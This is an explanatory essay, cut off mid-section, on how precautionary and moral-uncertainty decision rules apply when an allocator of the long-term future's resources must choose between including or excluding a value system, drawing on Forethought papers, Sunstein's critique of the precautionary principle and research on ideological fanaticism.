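# Precaution when both excluding and including a value system risk catastrophe

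## What is being decided, and why does caution point both ways?

Precaution means acting to prevent a serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm is likely. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have turned the idea into several decision rules, which are easy to follow when one option is plainly safe, as when a town can close a bridge that it doubts is strong enough. The rules are much harder to follow when every option, including doing nothing, might lead to catastrophe. An extreme case is deciding how to divide the long-term future's resources among groups whose moral aims conflict. Shutting a group out might destroy most of the future's potential value, and letting it in might supply the resources for atrocities.

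Here, a value system is a set of aims and moral commitments that a group would use resources to pursue. Examples include religions, political ideologies, and philosophical doctrines such as total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The allocator is whoever decides which value systems receive a share of future resources. It might be a legislature, a treaty conference, or no one in particular, as when the first party to reach a resource keeps it.

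*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives an example of what a share could be. Most people hold fairly ordinary views about the good life, and a small group holds total utilitarianism. The majority turns the Milky Way into the society it wants, while the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets a future it considers close to the best possible. Real shares could be more complicated, because a group might hold star systems outright or under rules about their use. A rule that forbids the one thing a group wants to do with its resources comes close to giving it no share. One such rule could concern whether owners may create beings that suffer egregiously, which Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists as an open question.

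### Why anyone would have to decide

There is no allocator today. Some writers expect the decision to arise within decades because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that AGI could greatly speed up research, and that the resulting burst of technology could make space settlement practical soon afterwards. According to the paper, the sun's total output over minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. It also argues that if a star system is far easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds it at the start can keep it indefinitely.

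AGI could also preserve the terms of the first settlement. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AGI in several places, and reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from its goals. *AGI and lock in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that such institutions could pursue a chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

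The decision could fall to a company, a single country or a multilateral project. Whoever builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) has to settle whose instructions or which constitution it follows, and the project's governing board would most naturally have the last word. Forethought infers that the project would determine what happens next in the world for some period, even if it then chose to hand power back. The procedure matters as much as who decides. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that resources will go to whichever country or company seizes them first. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a principled scheme could rest on misguided principles.

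Every step in this argument is a forecast, and many people doubt it. Forethought supposes that the relevant parties ignore proposals for governing space expansion because they consider very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years vanishingly unlikely. It also thinks the world will probably not choose to delay the scramble for space resources, though it favours agreements with an expiry date, which would put off a final decision. Its model is Intelsat, the satellite network that countries founded on interim terms. Talks on definitive terms began after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years after that. The question of who decides is also still under discussion, since Forethought's page on William MacAskill, the philosopher behind much of this writing, lists papers from January 2026 on world government after AGI and on the design of an international AGI project.

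### Two mistakes and a worked example

An allocator can err by denying a share to a value system that deserved one (wrongful exclusion) or by giving a share to a value system that should have had none (wrongful inclusion).

Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* uses drug law to illustrate wrongful exclusion. Most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelics, and a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only good, could see this as a ban on the best goods money can buy. An example of wrongful inclusion would be granting star systems to a ruler who tortures enemies for entertainment, a danger Forethought associates with the kind of person likely to become a global dictator. An allocator who admits every applicant avoids all wrongful exclusions but makes every possible wrongful inclusion, and admitting no one has the opposite result.

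Words like "deserved" suggest that there is a correct moral view for the allocator to get right or wrong. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that readers who reject objective moral facts take "the correct view" to mean the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

This example is simple enough to test any decision rule on. An allocator must decide whether to include or exclude one value system, V. V's projects are atrocities according to Theory A and the great good according to Theory B. One of the theories is true, but the allocator does not know which.

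| | If theory A is true | If theory B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Include V | −100 | +80 |
| Exclude V | +20 | −70 |

On theory A, exclusion is mildly good because the resources go to something decent instead. On theory B, exclusion is a disaster because the great good never comes about. The numbers are invented, and estimating how bad each mistake could really be requires evidence. The table also assumes that a point is worth the same in both columns. Later sections give reasons to doubt this.

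V can also be partly included. Let *s* be V's share, from 0 (exclusion) to 1 (full inclusion), and assume the outcome's value changes linearly with *s*. The outcome is then worth 20 − 120*s* if theory A is true and −70 + 150*s* if theory B is true. At *s* = 0.5, it is worth −40 if A is true and +5 if B is true.

The allocator's difficulty is moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral theory is correct rather than about the facts. It may know exactly what V's followers would build and still not know whether to welcome it. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) gives the more familiar example of a government that knows exactly how a carbon tax would affect people now and later, but does not know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive today.

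### The expected-value answer

MacAskill and Ord propose that people treat moral uncertainty just as they treat uncertainty about facts. The allocator starts with its credence in each theory, meaning its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. It then works out the expected value of each option, which is the average of the option's possible values, each weighted by its probability, and takes the option with the highest. (MacAskill and Ord speak of "choice-worthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, where the table speaks of value.)

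Write *p* for the credence in theory A, so that the credence in theory B is 1 − *p*.

- Include V: −100*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 180*p*
- Exclude V: 20*p* − 70(1 − *p*) = 90*p* − 70

Inclusion has the higher expected value when 80 − 180*p* is greater than 90*p* − 70, or when *p* is below 5/9 (about 0.56). At a credence of 0.5, the allocator includes V because inclusion has an expected value of −10 and exclusion has −25. At 0.6, it excludes V because exclusion has an expected value of −16 and inclusion has −28. The threshold is slightly above one half because the values of the two options differ by 150 if B is true but by only 120 if A is true.

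If the credence *p* is between 4/9 and 7/9, both options have negative expected value, so an allocator this uncertain should expect to do harm whichever it picks. A partial share does not help. The expected value of a share *s* is 90*p* − 70 + *s*(150 − 270*p*), which is linear in *s*, so the best share is always 0 or 1 unless *p* is exactly 5/9, where every share gives −20.

### Why count moral uncertainty at all?

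MacAskill and Ord begin with the example of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she finds the opposite view plausible. Of the theories she takes seriously, one counts against the foie gras and none counts against the risotto. Choosing the foie gras looks like a mistake even if animals turn out not to matter, which makes sense only if her doubts affect what she should do.

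They add that people who are unsure what is right cannot follow the advice to "do what is actually right". Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. Giving the whole vial to the human provides 50 units of welfare, and giving it to the chimpanzee provides 100. Splitting it gives each of them 49. If chimpanzees count for nothing, the split is worth 49 and the best option is worth 50. If they count fully, the split is worth 98 and the best option is worth 100. Splitting the drug is sensible even though Susan can be certain it is slightly wrong, because giving it all to either patient risks a grave wrong.

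The case for taking moral uncertainty seriously also applies to V, but the allocator has no hedge as good as Susan's, which comes close to the best option on both theories. Giving V half a share falls 60 points short of the best outcome if A is true and 75 points short if B is true.

Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, denies that moral uncertainty affects what a person should do. On her view, people should do what is in fact morally required, however uncertain they are. Otherwise, she argues, holding a false moral view would excuse wrongdoing. An allocator who funded atrocities after a careful calculation could cite the calculation as an excuse. *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* replies that an approach that takes moral uncertainty into account can avoid this result if it uses epistemic probabilities, which reflect what the evidence supports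 and not merely what the agent believes. Harman may well be right about blame, but her principle still gives the allocator no way to choose, because the allocator cannot tell which act is required.

### Following one's favourite theory

A simpler way to act under moral uncertainty is to follow the theory one finds most credible and set the others aside. Philosophers call this My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already behave this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. Under this rule, the allocator excludes V when *p* is above 1/2 and includes V when *p* is below 1/2. The rule therefore differs from expected value only when *p* is between 1/2 and 5/9, where the allocator thinks A more likely but expected value favours inclusion because the stakes are higher on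 B.

My Favourite Theory is most defensible in that narrow band. Claiming that theory B has the higher stakes requires comparing a point on B with a point on theory A, and moral theories typically do not include a way to compare their evaluations with those of other theories. My Favourite Theory does not require this comparison, so an allocator who thinks the table's common scale has no basis has a serious reason to prefer it.

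MacAskill and Ord object that the verdict of My Favourite Theory depends on how theories are divided. Suppose the allocator gives a credence of 0.6 to theory A, which excludes V, and 0.4 to theory B, which includes it. The allocator then notices that A comes in two versions, which agree about V and differ on some minor point. If each version gets 0.3, B becomes the favourite and V is included, though nobody has learned anything about V. Defenders reply that two versions count as one theory if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and Ord respond with the example of a woman who is 98% sure of prioritarianism (the view that benefits to the worse off matter more) but splits that credence evenly among 98 versions of it, which differ in rare cases. Her remaining 2% is in utilitarianism, so under the rule she must follow utilitarianism. Gustafsson replies that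 if the versions of prioritarianism obviously belong together, then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it.

Gustafsson, who had earlier defended My Favourite Theory with Olle Torpman, now rejects it for a different reason. Suppose an agent gives two theories equal credence and knows that a new argument will soon raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, but doesn't know which. Whichever theory gains, the agent will then choose between an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on its rival, and an option worth 4 on both. An agent who follows My Favourite Theory will always pick the 5-and-1 option. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the new argument will favour it, so this policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always picking the other option is worth 4. The sums are the same if the second theory is true.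 My Favourite Theory therefore leads to a plan that is worse in expectation on both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing one theory's units with the other's.

This objection does not apply to an allocator that has only one ruling to make and expects no new arguments, but it may apply to one that expects its moral views to develop before it rules.

### Caution in both directions

The arguments for expected value are stronger, but to use it the allocator needs a credence in theory A, which nobody knows how to measure. No record of past cases shows how often theories like A turn out to be true. The parties will dispute the figure, and changing it from 0.55 to 0.56 reverses the verdict on V. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) raises an objection to the method itself, that theories which assign very high stakes to most situations can dominate the calculation.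 A natural response is to look for a rule that needs no credence, and the most obvious candidate is "better safe than sorry".

Harman describes an argument for caution and rejects it. Someone is 90% sure that an act is required, though failing to do it would be only a minor wrong, and 10% sure that the same act is deeply wrong. A 10% chance of doing something deeply wrong seems too much to risk, so the cautious course is to refrain. This argument depends on only one of the two mistakes being grave, but with V both are. If the allocator is 90% sure of theory A, excluding V carries a 10% chance of destroying the great good, so by the same reasoning the cautious course is to include V. If it is 90% sure of theory B, including V carries a 10% chance of funding atrocities, so the cautious course is to exclude V. In each case this reasoning overturns the more probable verdict, yet anyone who prefers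 that verdict can use the same reasoning to defend it, since the mistake on the other side is also grave and far more likely.

People with opposed ideologies can each appeal to caution to justify entrenching their own values. Forethought notes that a liberal who fears a future fascist takeover may think it morally reckless not to entrench liberal values, and that a fascist could reason the same way about losing power to communists or liberal democrats.

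Someone might answer that exclusion must be safer because −100 is worse than −70. This argument uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A defender of V could appeal instead to minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret under a given theory is the gap between what it yields and what the best available option would have yielded if that theory is true. Neither rule uses credences, and both can fairly be called cautious.

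## How bad could each mistake be?

### A narrow target

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse claim that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, which they define as having at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. Excluding a value system would therefore probably do more harm than it would if many value systems produced futures of roughly equal worth.

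Here, a future has less than half the value of a near-best future if a coin toss between the near-best future and early extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that, on this definition, their view is not intuitively obvious, because it means preferring a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that would strike most people as wonderful.

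MacAskill and Moorhouse look for flaws that could deprive a seemingly ideal society of much of its potential value without its members noticing. In their test case, which they call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. This society might still be too small, since a galaxy of flourishing people could be worth billions of times as much as a single solar system. It might misunderstand wellbeing. If conscious experience is all that matters, lives full of striving and friendship waste resources that could have produced far more bliss, but if autonomy and growth matter too, a galaxy of blissful machines may be nearly worthless. The society might own digital minds as property when they deserve rights. Or it might give them votes and lose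 control to them, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

Avoiding one of these flaws often means risking its opposite. Some environmentalists would want to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature reserve. But anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock would see that as an enormous waste. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that there is often no safe option, meaning one that guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

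They use a simple model to show how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.9th percentile, is worth about 0.48. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, or 7% of the best. About 1.5% of futures are mostly great.

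This result depends on multiplying the five factors. If value were their average, a middling future would be worth 0.5 and the best feasible one about 0.87, so well over half of all futures would be mostly great. The model illustrates the narrow-target claim but gives no independent reason to believe it. Support for the claim has to come from the examples and from the judgment that a single flaw can spoil nearly everything.

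If the target is narrow, excluding the correct value system is a worse mistake for the allocator, because the remaining groups would probably miss most of the value. But V is also less likely to be correct, because most value systems miss a narrow target. V's followers therefore can't argue for their inclusion just by claiming that the target is narrow. They also need some reason to think that their own aims are close to it.

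Exclusion would matter less if everyone eventually reached the correct view, since the included groups would then build whatever V would have built. Forethought doubts this will happen. People now agree about goods like health and wealth largely because they help with almost any goal, and the agreement may end once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. Some agreement also comes from pressure, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long conflict with the US government. More reflection could even make people's views diverge, just as two people who set off from the same spot will still be close together after walking ten metres each but may be far apart after 100 miles.

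MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After considering arguments about convergence and compromise, he raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5% to 10%. These figures are personal judgements, and the size of the revision suggests that the arguments constrain them only loosely.

### Catastrophes that go unnoticed

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams gives another reason to worry about exclusion. He argues that every society, including today's most enlightened ones, is probably committing some grave wrong that it doesn't recognise. He infers this partly from history. Most past societies accepted practices, such as slavery, that later generations found monstrous, and their members often sincerely thought they did nothing wrong. He also argues that there are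 many ways to go wrong. A society can be mistaken about whose interests count, what harms them and what it owes to whom, and one serious mistake is enough. To illustrate, a society with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 independent questions right would have only a 36% chance of getting them all right.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a present-day catastrophe is easy to find. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and the two suggest this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. They add that the world looks deeply flawed from many other moral perspectives. People who believe that abortion is killing see more than 70 million deaths a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and many religious believers see most of humanity following the wrong faith. These complaints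 can't all be correct, but if even one is, the present is a catastrophe.

An allocator that screened out whatever most people found absurd or offensive would have screened out abolitionists in many slave-owning societies. That is a good reason to distrust unpopularity as a test, but not to trust any particular unpopular group, because we can know that a society has made some grave error without knowing who has spotted it. Williams's argument also counts against easy inclusion. If whole societies can fail to notice an atrocity while committing it, an allocator could examine V's plans carefully and still approve an atrocity.

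### Lost gains from moral trade

Exclusion also removes a potential trading partner. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes exchanges that leave each side thinking the world has become morally better. Someone who cares mostly about animals might give to a poverty charity if someone who cares mostly about poverty stops eating meat. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik argues that groups fighting for control of the future can each expect to do better by compromising than by gambling on a winner-takes-all contest.

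The gains from a trade between two groups may be modest. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes two people who each own a galaxy, one who cares about pleasure and one who cares about freedom. Each could adjust their own galaxy to suit the other while giving up little of what they value. Even if both galaxies became almost perfect by both standards, each owner would get the equivalent of about two ideal galaxies instead of one, so trade at most doubles the value.

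Much larger gains are possible when many people share a minor interest. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with either simulations of themselves or happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and a galaxy of happy civilisations at 1, whoever owns it. Nobody values simulations of other people. Acting alone, each person chooses simulations and gets 1,000. If they all switch, everyone gets 1,000,000, a thousandfold gain, because each person values all million galaxies of happy civilisations. Forethought calls the happy civilisations a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons.

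If one person were excluded from this arrangement, the others would lose almost nothing. But if exclusions left only 500 owners, switching would give each of them 500 instead of 1,000, and the trade would collapse. This argument therefore supports spreading resources widely, but it does little to settle whether any one group must be included.

Owners would also have to cooperate, but each has a strong incentive to let others contribute, because any single owner who goes back to simulations gains 1,000 and loses only 1. Governments solve this problem today by taxing people, and Forethought found voluntary contracts less promising than it had hoped. The thousandfold figure also holds only if an extra galaxy is always worth as much as the last one. People who devote a fixed share of their budget to moral causes, whatever the price, wouldn't switch. The shared aim might also be worthless or bad.

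### The record of ideological fanaticism

Some groups would refuse to trade at all. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), by David Althaus and co-authors, argues that fanatics tend to see compromise as betrayal and often have goals that no arrangement can reconcile with other people's. For example, no shared society could satisfy both Nazis and Jews.

Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism by three characteristics:

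- absolute certainty about facts and morals
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them"
- a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence

The most dangerous cases combine all three. A Nazi who reasoned carefully from evidence would at least remain open to changing his mind. Strong conviction alone isn't ideological fanaticism. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence. Ideological fanaticism is different from the "fanaticism" in debates about moral uncertainty, where theories with very high stakes dominate a calculation.

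To measure the harm, they listed the ten deadliest cases of intentional mass killing since 1800. They judged that fanaticism was a major driver of eight, including the Taiping Rebellion, Stalin's and Mao's killings and the atrocities of the Second World War. Of the other two, they attributed King Leopold's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between states. The ten cases account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in atrocities since 1800 that killed more than 100,000 people. In a broader analysis of events with over 500,000 deaths, they attributed 69% of the deaths to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical ones.

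These totals depend on many judgement calls, which Althaus and his co-authors discuss. They split the Second World War into three entries. They included the Soviet famine in Ukraine because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. They left out the famines in British India and Mao's Great Leap Forward, which each killed roughly 25 to 30 million people, because they consider those deaths unintended. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the count from eight to seven. Most of these changes would not alter the broad finding.

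The finding's relevance to an allocator is less clear. The definition of fanaticism includes readiness for violence, so some link between fanaticism and killing is guaranteed. The study also starts from atrocities and looks back at their causes, but an allocator deciding about V needs to know how often movements like V go on to commit atrocities. A list of the worst cases can't show that because it omits the fanatical movements that never killed many people.

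The authors' main reason for expecting worse in future is a change in where harm comes from. Disease and accidents still cause far more harm than malice does, but a civilisation with very advanced technology could largely prevent them. What happened would then depend more on what powerful people wanted. Even if fanatics controlled only 1% of the accessible universe, they could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. (Ordinary value systems might also produce vast suffering as a by-product.)

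### A survey on eternal punishment

To find out how common it is to want others to suffer forever, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. They kept the 1,084 responses (about 35%) from people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and did not clearly contradict themselves. For example, they removed people who said that 80% of humanity deserves a very happy life and 60% deserves unbearable pain forever.

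One question asked whether people should create hell, if it doesn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two others asked whether the participant wanted a system to exist that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and whether they would create one. Because people may agree with such statements carelessly, the authors counted only those who also chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

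| Statement, combined with both further answers | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Requiring all three answers greatly reduced the percentages. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% gave all three answers. The Pakistani data are the weakest, since only 13% of that sample met the inclusion criteria. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar but somewhat less punitive answers.

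The percentages aren't reliable estimates for whole countries, because the participants came from online panels that don't represent their populations. Some participants were probably rushing to earn money, and the questions may have meant different things in different languages. Many people might also answer a question about punishing evil simply to express disapproval of evil. Support for creating hell correlated only moderately with measures of fanaticism, with coefficients between 0.26 and 0.37. According to the paper, there is also no known case of a serious theologian calling for people to build a hell themselves.

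Answering a survey is usually very different from acting. The paper argues that advanced AI could narrow the gap, since a person might only have to state a wish and a machine would carry it out. This worry is reasonable for a dictator or a small group. In a larger group, other members might object, and the survey didn't test whether people would keep their answers after discussion or reflection. Still, the results show that an allocator shouldn't assume such wishes are extremely rare.

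### Atrocities without fanatics

One reader of the essay objected that people can commit atrocities without much ideology. The Mongols, for example, didn't think their enemies were evil and simply wanted an empire. On this view, ideology often accompanies violence that would have happened anyway, and the real danger is an imbalance of power, which let the Mongols and later the European colonisers do as they liked. The authors replied that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and would remain open to trade. They added that American dominance between about 1990 and 2015 coincided with relatively few wars between states. The reader answered that even a benevolent power's values can change, so it is safer to spread power out.

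The reply is convincing about the worst outcomes, but the objection still matters to an allocator. If imbalances of power cause much of the harm, the size of a group's share may be as dangerous as its beliefs, and a test for fanaticism would not exclude a conqueror like Genghis Khan who isn't a fanatic.

Critics have also pointed to harm done by people who thought of themselves as rational and humane. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge, with encouragement from Western governments that claimed to defend freedom. A defender of the study can answer that liberal societies have courts, elections and a free press to expose such crimes, and this answer has some force. A defender can also say that the anti-communism behind the purge was itself fanatical. That answer is risky, because if any ideology counts as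 fanatical once its supporters kill on a large scale, no atrocity could count against the theory. Communists can similarly say that Stalin betrayed their principles, and an allocator from a liberal society would have to apply the same test to its own side.

### Threats that someone carries out

A group can cause an atrocity without wanting one. Suppose group X wants more star systems, and group Y cares above all about preventing suffering. X makes a binding commitment to create vast suffering unless Y hands over some of its resources. X has no interest in suffering and threatens it only because Y abhors it, so X can demand more the more Y cares about preventing it.

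If Y gives in, X gains and others learn that the tactic works. If Y refuses, X has to carry out the threat or lose credibility in later disputes. Two well-informed parties would try to settle before then, but they might fail. X might think Y is bluffing, or might not find out in time that Y, to discourage threats, has adopted a policy of never giving in.

Executed threats could matter a great deal even if they used only a small share of resources. Let *e* be the fraction of all resources spent carrying out threats. Suppose that, on Y's view, each unit spent this way does *k* times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If all other resources are spent perfectly, the future is worth (1 − *e*) − *ke*, where 1 is the value of a perfect future. With *e* at 1%, the total is 0.98 if *k* is 1 and 0.89 if *k* is 10. If *k* is 99, the total is zero, even though 99% of resources went to the best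 possible use. Some views that give great weight to extreme suffering would put *k* that high or higher, and X has an incentive to design the threat to make *k* as large as possible. Nobody has a good estimate of *e* or *k*.

Fanatics may be especially good at making threats. Althaus and his co-authors argue that people tend to believe a fanatic who threatens them and to doubt one who promises to help, which makes peaceful bargains harder to reach. They also note MacAskill's concern that agents might change their own preferences to value suffering so that they can bargain from a stronger position.

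A share would give V resources it could use to make threats. Excluding V doesn't remove the danger if V already has power, and the authors warn that trying to disempower fanatics whatever the consequences would risk conflict. They propose a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering. Such a law would rule out the worst threats if someone could enforce it, but how to enforce it across intergalactic distances is an open question.

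### What rests on data

Only the work on fanaticism tries to measure either catastrophe, and its data are past killings and stated attitudes. Predicting from these what a group would do with a galaxy takes further argument. Williams cites real history, but his conclusion about the present is an inference from it. The narrow-target claim, the thousandfold gains from trade and the danger of threats being carried out rest on argument alone, and their numbers come from chosen assumptions.

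An allocator that gave weight only to measured harms would lean towards exclusion, because historians can roughly count the deaths from wrongful inclusion, but nobody can measure what was lost when wrongful exclusion prevented a better future. This lack of data is not evidence that wrongful exclusion would be the smaller mistake.

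## Does precaution give any advice when every option is dangerous?

An allocator that can't measure either of its possible mistakes is much like a regulator facing a new chemical. Regulators in that position have often turned to the precautionary principle, which is a name for several related rules.

### Weak and strong versions

The UN's 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to delay cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) contains a stronger version, under which, where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Other rules fall between the two, requiring a margin of safety or the best available technology for activities whose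 dangers are uncertain.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the weak version a truism, but a useful one because some people demand proof before acting. For example, in a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem.

The weak version rules out two bad arguments but leaves the allocator free to include or exclude V. V's followers can't claim a share merely because nobody has proved their projects to be atrocities. Nor does the lack of proof that the projects are good allow V's opponents to ignore the harm of excluding V.

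### How a strong principle forbids everything

Sunstein's target is the strong version. He takes it to require regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. The risk has to be scientifically plausible, but the threshold is low. His argument has three steps:

1. Precautions have dangers of their own. They can deprive people of benefits, as when slow drug approval keeps a useful medicine from patients. They can push people towards a harmful substitute, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. They also cost money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.
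2. Many of these dangers are plausible enough to pass the same low threshold.
3. The strong principle therefore forbids the precaution as well as the activity. It forbids half measures too, since they carry some of each danger.

Arsenic in American drinking water is one of his cases. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The lower limit might save between five and 112 lives a year, so keeping the old one was dangerous. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency reported that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, after which people dug wells and drank even worse water.

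Some researchers also think expensive regulation causes deaths by making people poorer. Ralph Keeney estimated one death for every $7.25 million spent, which would mean about 28 deaths a year from the new limit. Another estimate, of one death per $15 million, would mean about 13. Sunstein doesn't vouch for these disputed figures, and his argument requires only that they be plausible. A compromise limit of 25 parts per billion would leave some arsenic in the water and still cost a good deal, so the strong principle forbids it too.

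When every option is dangerous, a regulator can still choose by comparing the sizes of the dangers. If the new limit would save 60 lives and cause 20 deaths, it is worth adopting. Sunstein welcomes this kind of weighing but points out that a precautionary principle amended to allow it looks much like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The allocator has a harder problem, because weighing the two dangers from V requires a credence in theory A, and precaution was appealing because it seemed to make that credence unnecessary.

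Whether the strong principle also forbids every partial share for V depends on what counts as a serious harm. A share of one third is worth −20 whichever theory is true, and any other share is worth less on one of the theories. If −20 is a serious harm, the principle forbids every share from 0 to 1. If only outcomes below −50 count, the principle permits any share between about 14% and 58%.

But −20 is a net figure. On theory A, a third of V's atrocities still happen, and the total is as high as −20 only because the remaining resources go to something decent. Anyone who thinks good done elsewhere can't make up for atrocities will conclude that the principle forbids this share too.

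### Why the principle seems to help

Many people nonetheless find the strong principle helpful. Sunstein argues that this is because they see only some of the dangers, and he uses psychology to explain which ones.

People generally dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. In experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it far more than people who had not received one. This makes the harms of a new technology more noticeable than the benefits that a ban would prevent. Opponents of genetically modified crops, for example, may think about ecological damage and forget that cheaper, more nutritious food could save lives in poor countries. Excluding V could seem safe for a similar reason, since nobody would feel the absence of a great good that has never existed.

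People also judge a danger more likely when examples come easily to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Demand for earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and falls as memories fade. Most people can picture a death camp, but few can picture what theory B would count as the great good. Probability neglect makes this worse, because people who focus on how terrible an outcome would be may stop asking how likely it is.

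Another influence is the belief that nature is benign. Most people think natural chemicals are safer than synthetic ones, but in one survey 85% of toxicologists disagreed. An allocator might similarly trust whatever would happen if it made no decision.

Finally, people overlook the side effects of regulation. Someone who thinks only about what V would do with a share may forget that V could fight if it got nothing.

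These biases don't always favour exclusion. V's followers may find the great good easy to imagine and the atrocities hard to take seriously. A vivid danger may also still be large. Sunstein accepts that people can be short-sighted and too optimistic, and that a precautionary principle sometimes corrects for this. But he replies that neglected interests are often on both sides, as with the environment in the dispute over nuclear power.

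### Four ways to trade one risk for another

A risk-risk trade-off occurs when reducing one risk creates or increases another. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener sort these trade-offs by whether the new risk involves the same type of harm as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. Sunstein cites their 1995 collection, *Risk versus Risk*.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
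| **Same type of harm** | Risk offset: people leave a costly water system and dig wells with more arsenic | Risk transfer: a flood wall sends the water into the next town |
| **Different type of harm** | Risk substitution: cutting ground-level ozone prevents some illness but may cause more skin cancer | Risk transformation: a country replaces nuclear power with coal, so its people face fewer accidents while the whole world warms |

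Excluding V is mainly a risk transformation. It removes a danger of atrocities against V's victims but creates a danger that the beings who would have enjoyed the great good will lose it. Some of those beings would never exist under exclusion, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can lose out by not existing. Exclusion may also create a risk offset, because a powerful group that loses its share might start a war and commit atrocities against the same victims.

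The choice about V differs from all these cases because at most one of the two feared harms is real. If theory A is true, excluding V destroys no great good, and if theory B is true, V's projects are not atrocities. Deaths from arsenic and from poverty, by contrast, are both bad, and a regulator can try to count them. Sunstein often favours gathering information over preparing for the worst, since research can turn an unknown danger into a measurable one. But further research on V's plans wouldn't show which theory is correct.

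### Steel's two tests

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel thinks that a strong precautionary principle can avoid paralysis. He treats every version of the principle as having three adjustable parts: how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate to the threat, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that a version must not rule out the precaution it recommends. *Efficiency* means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

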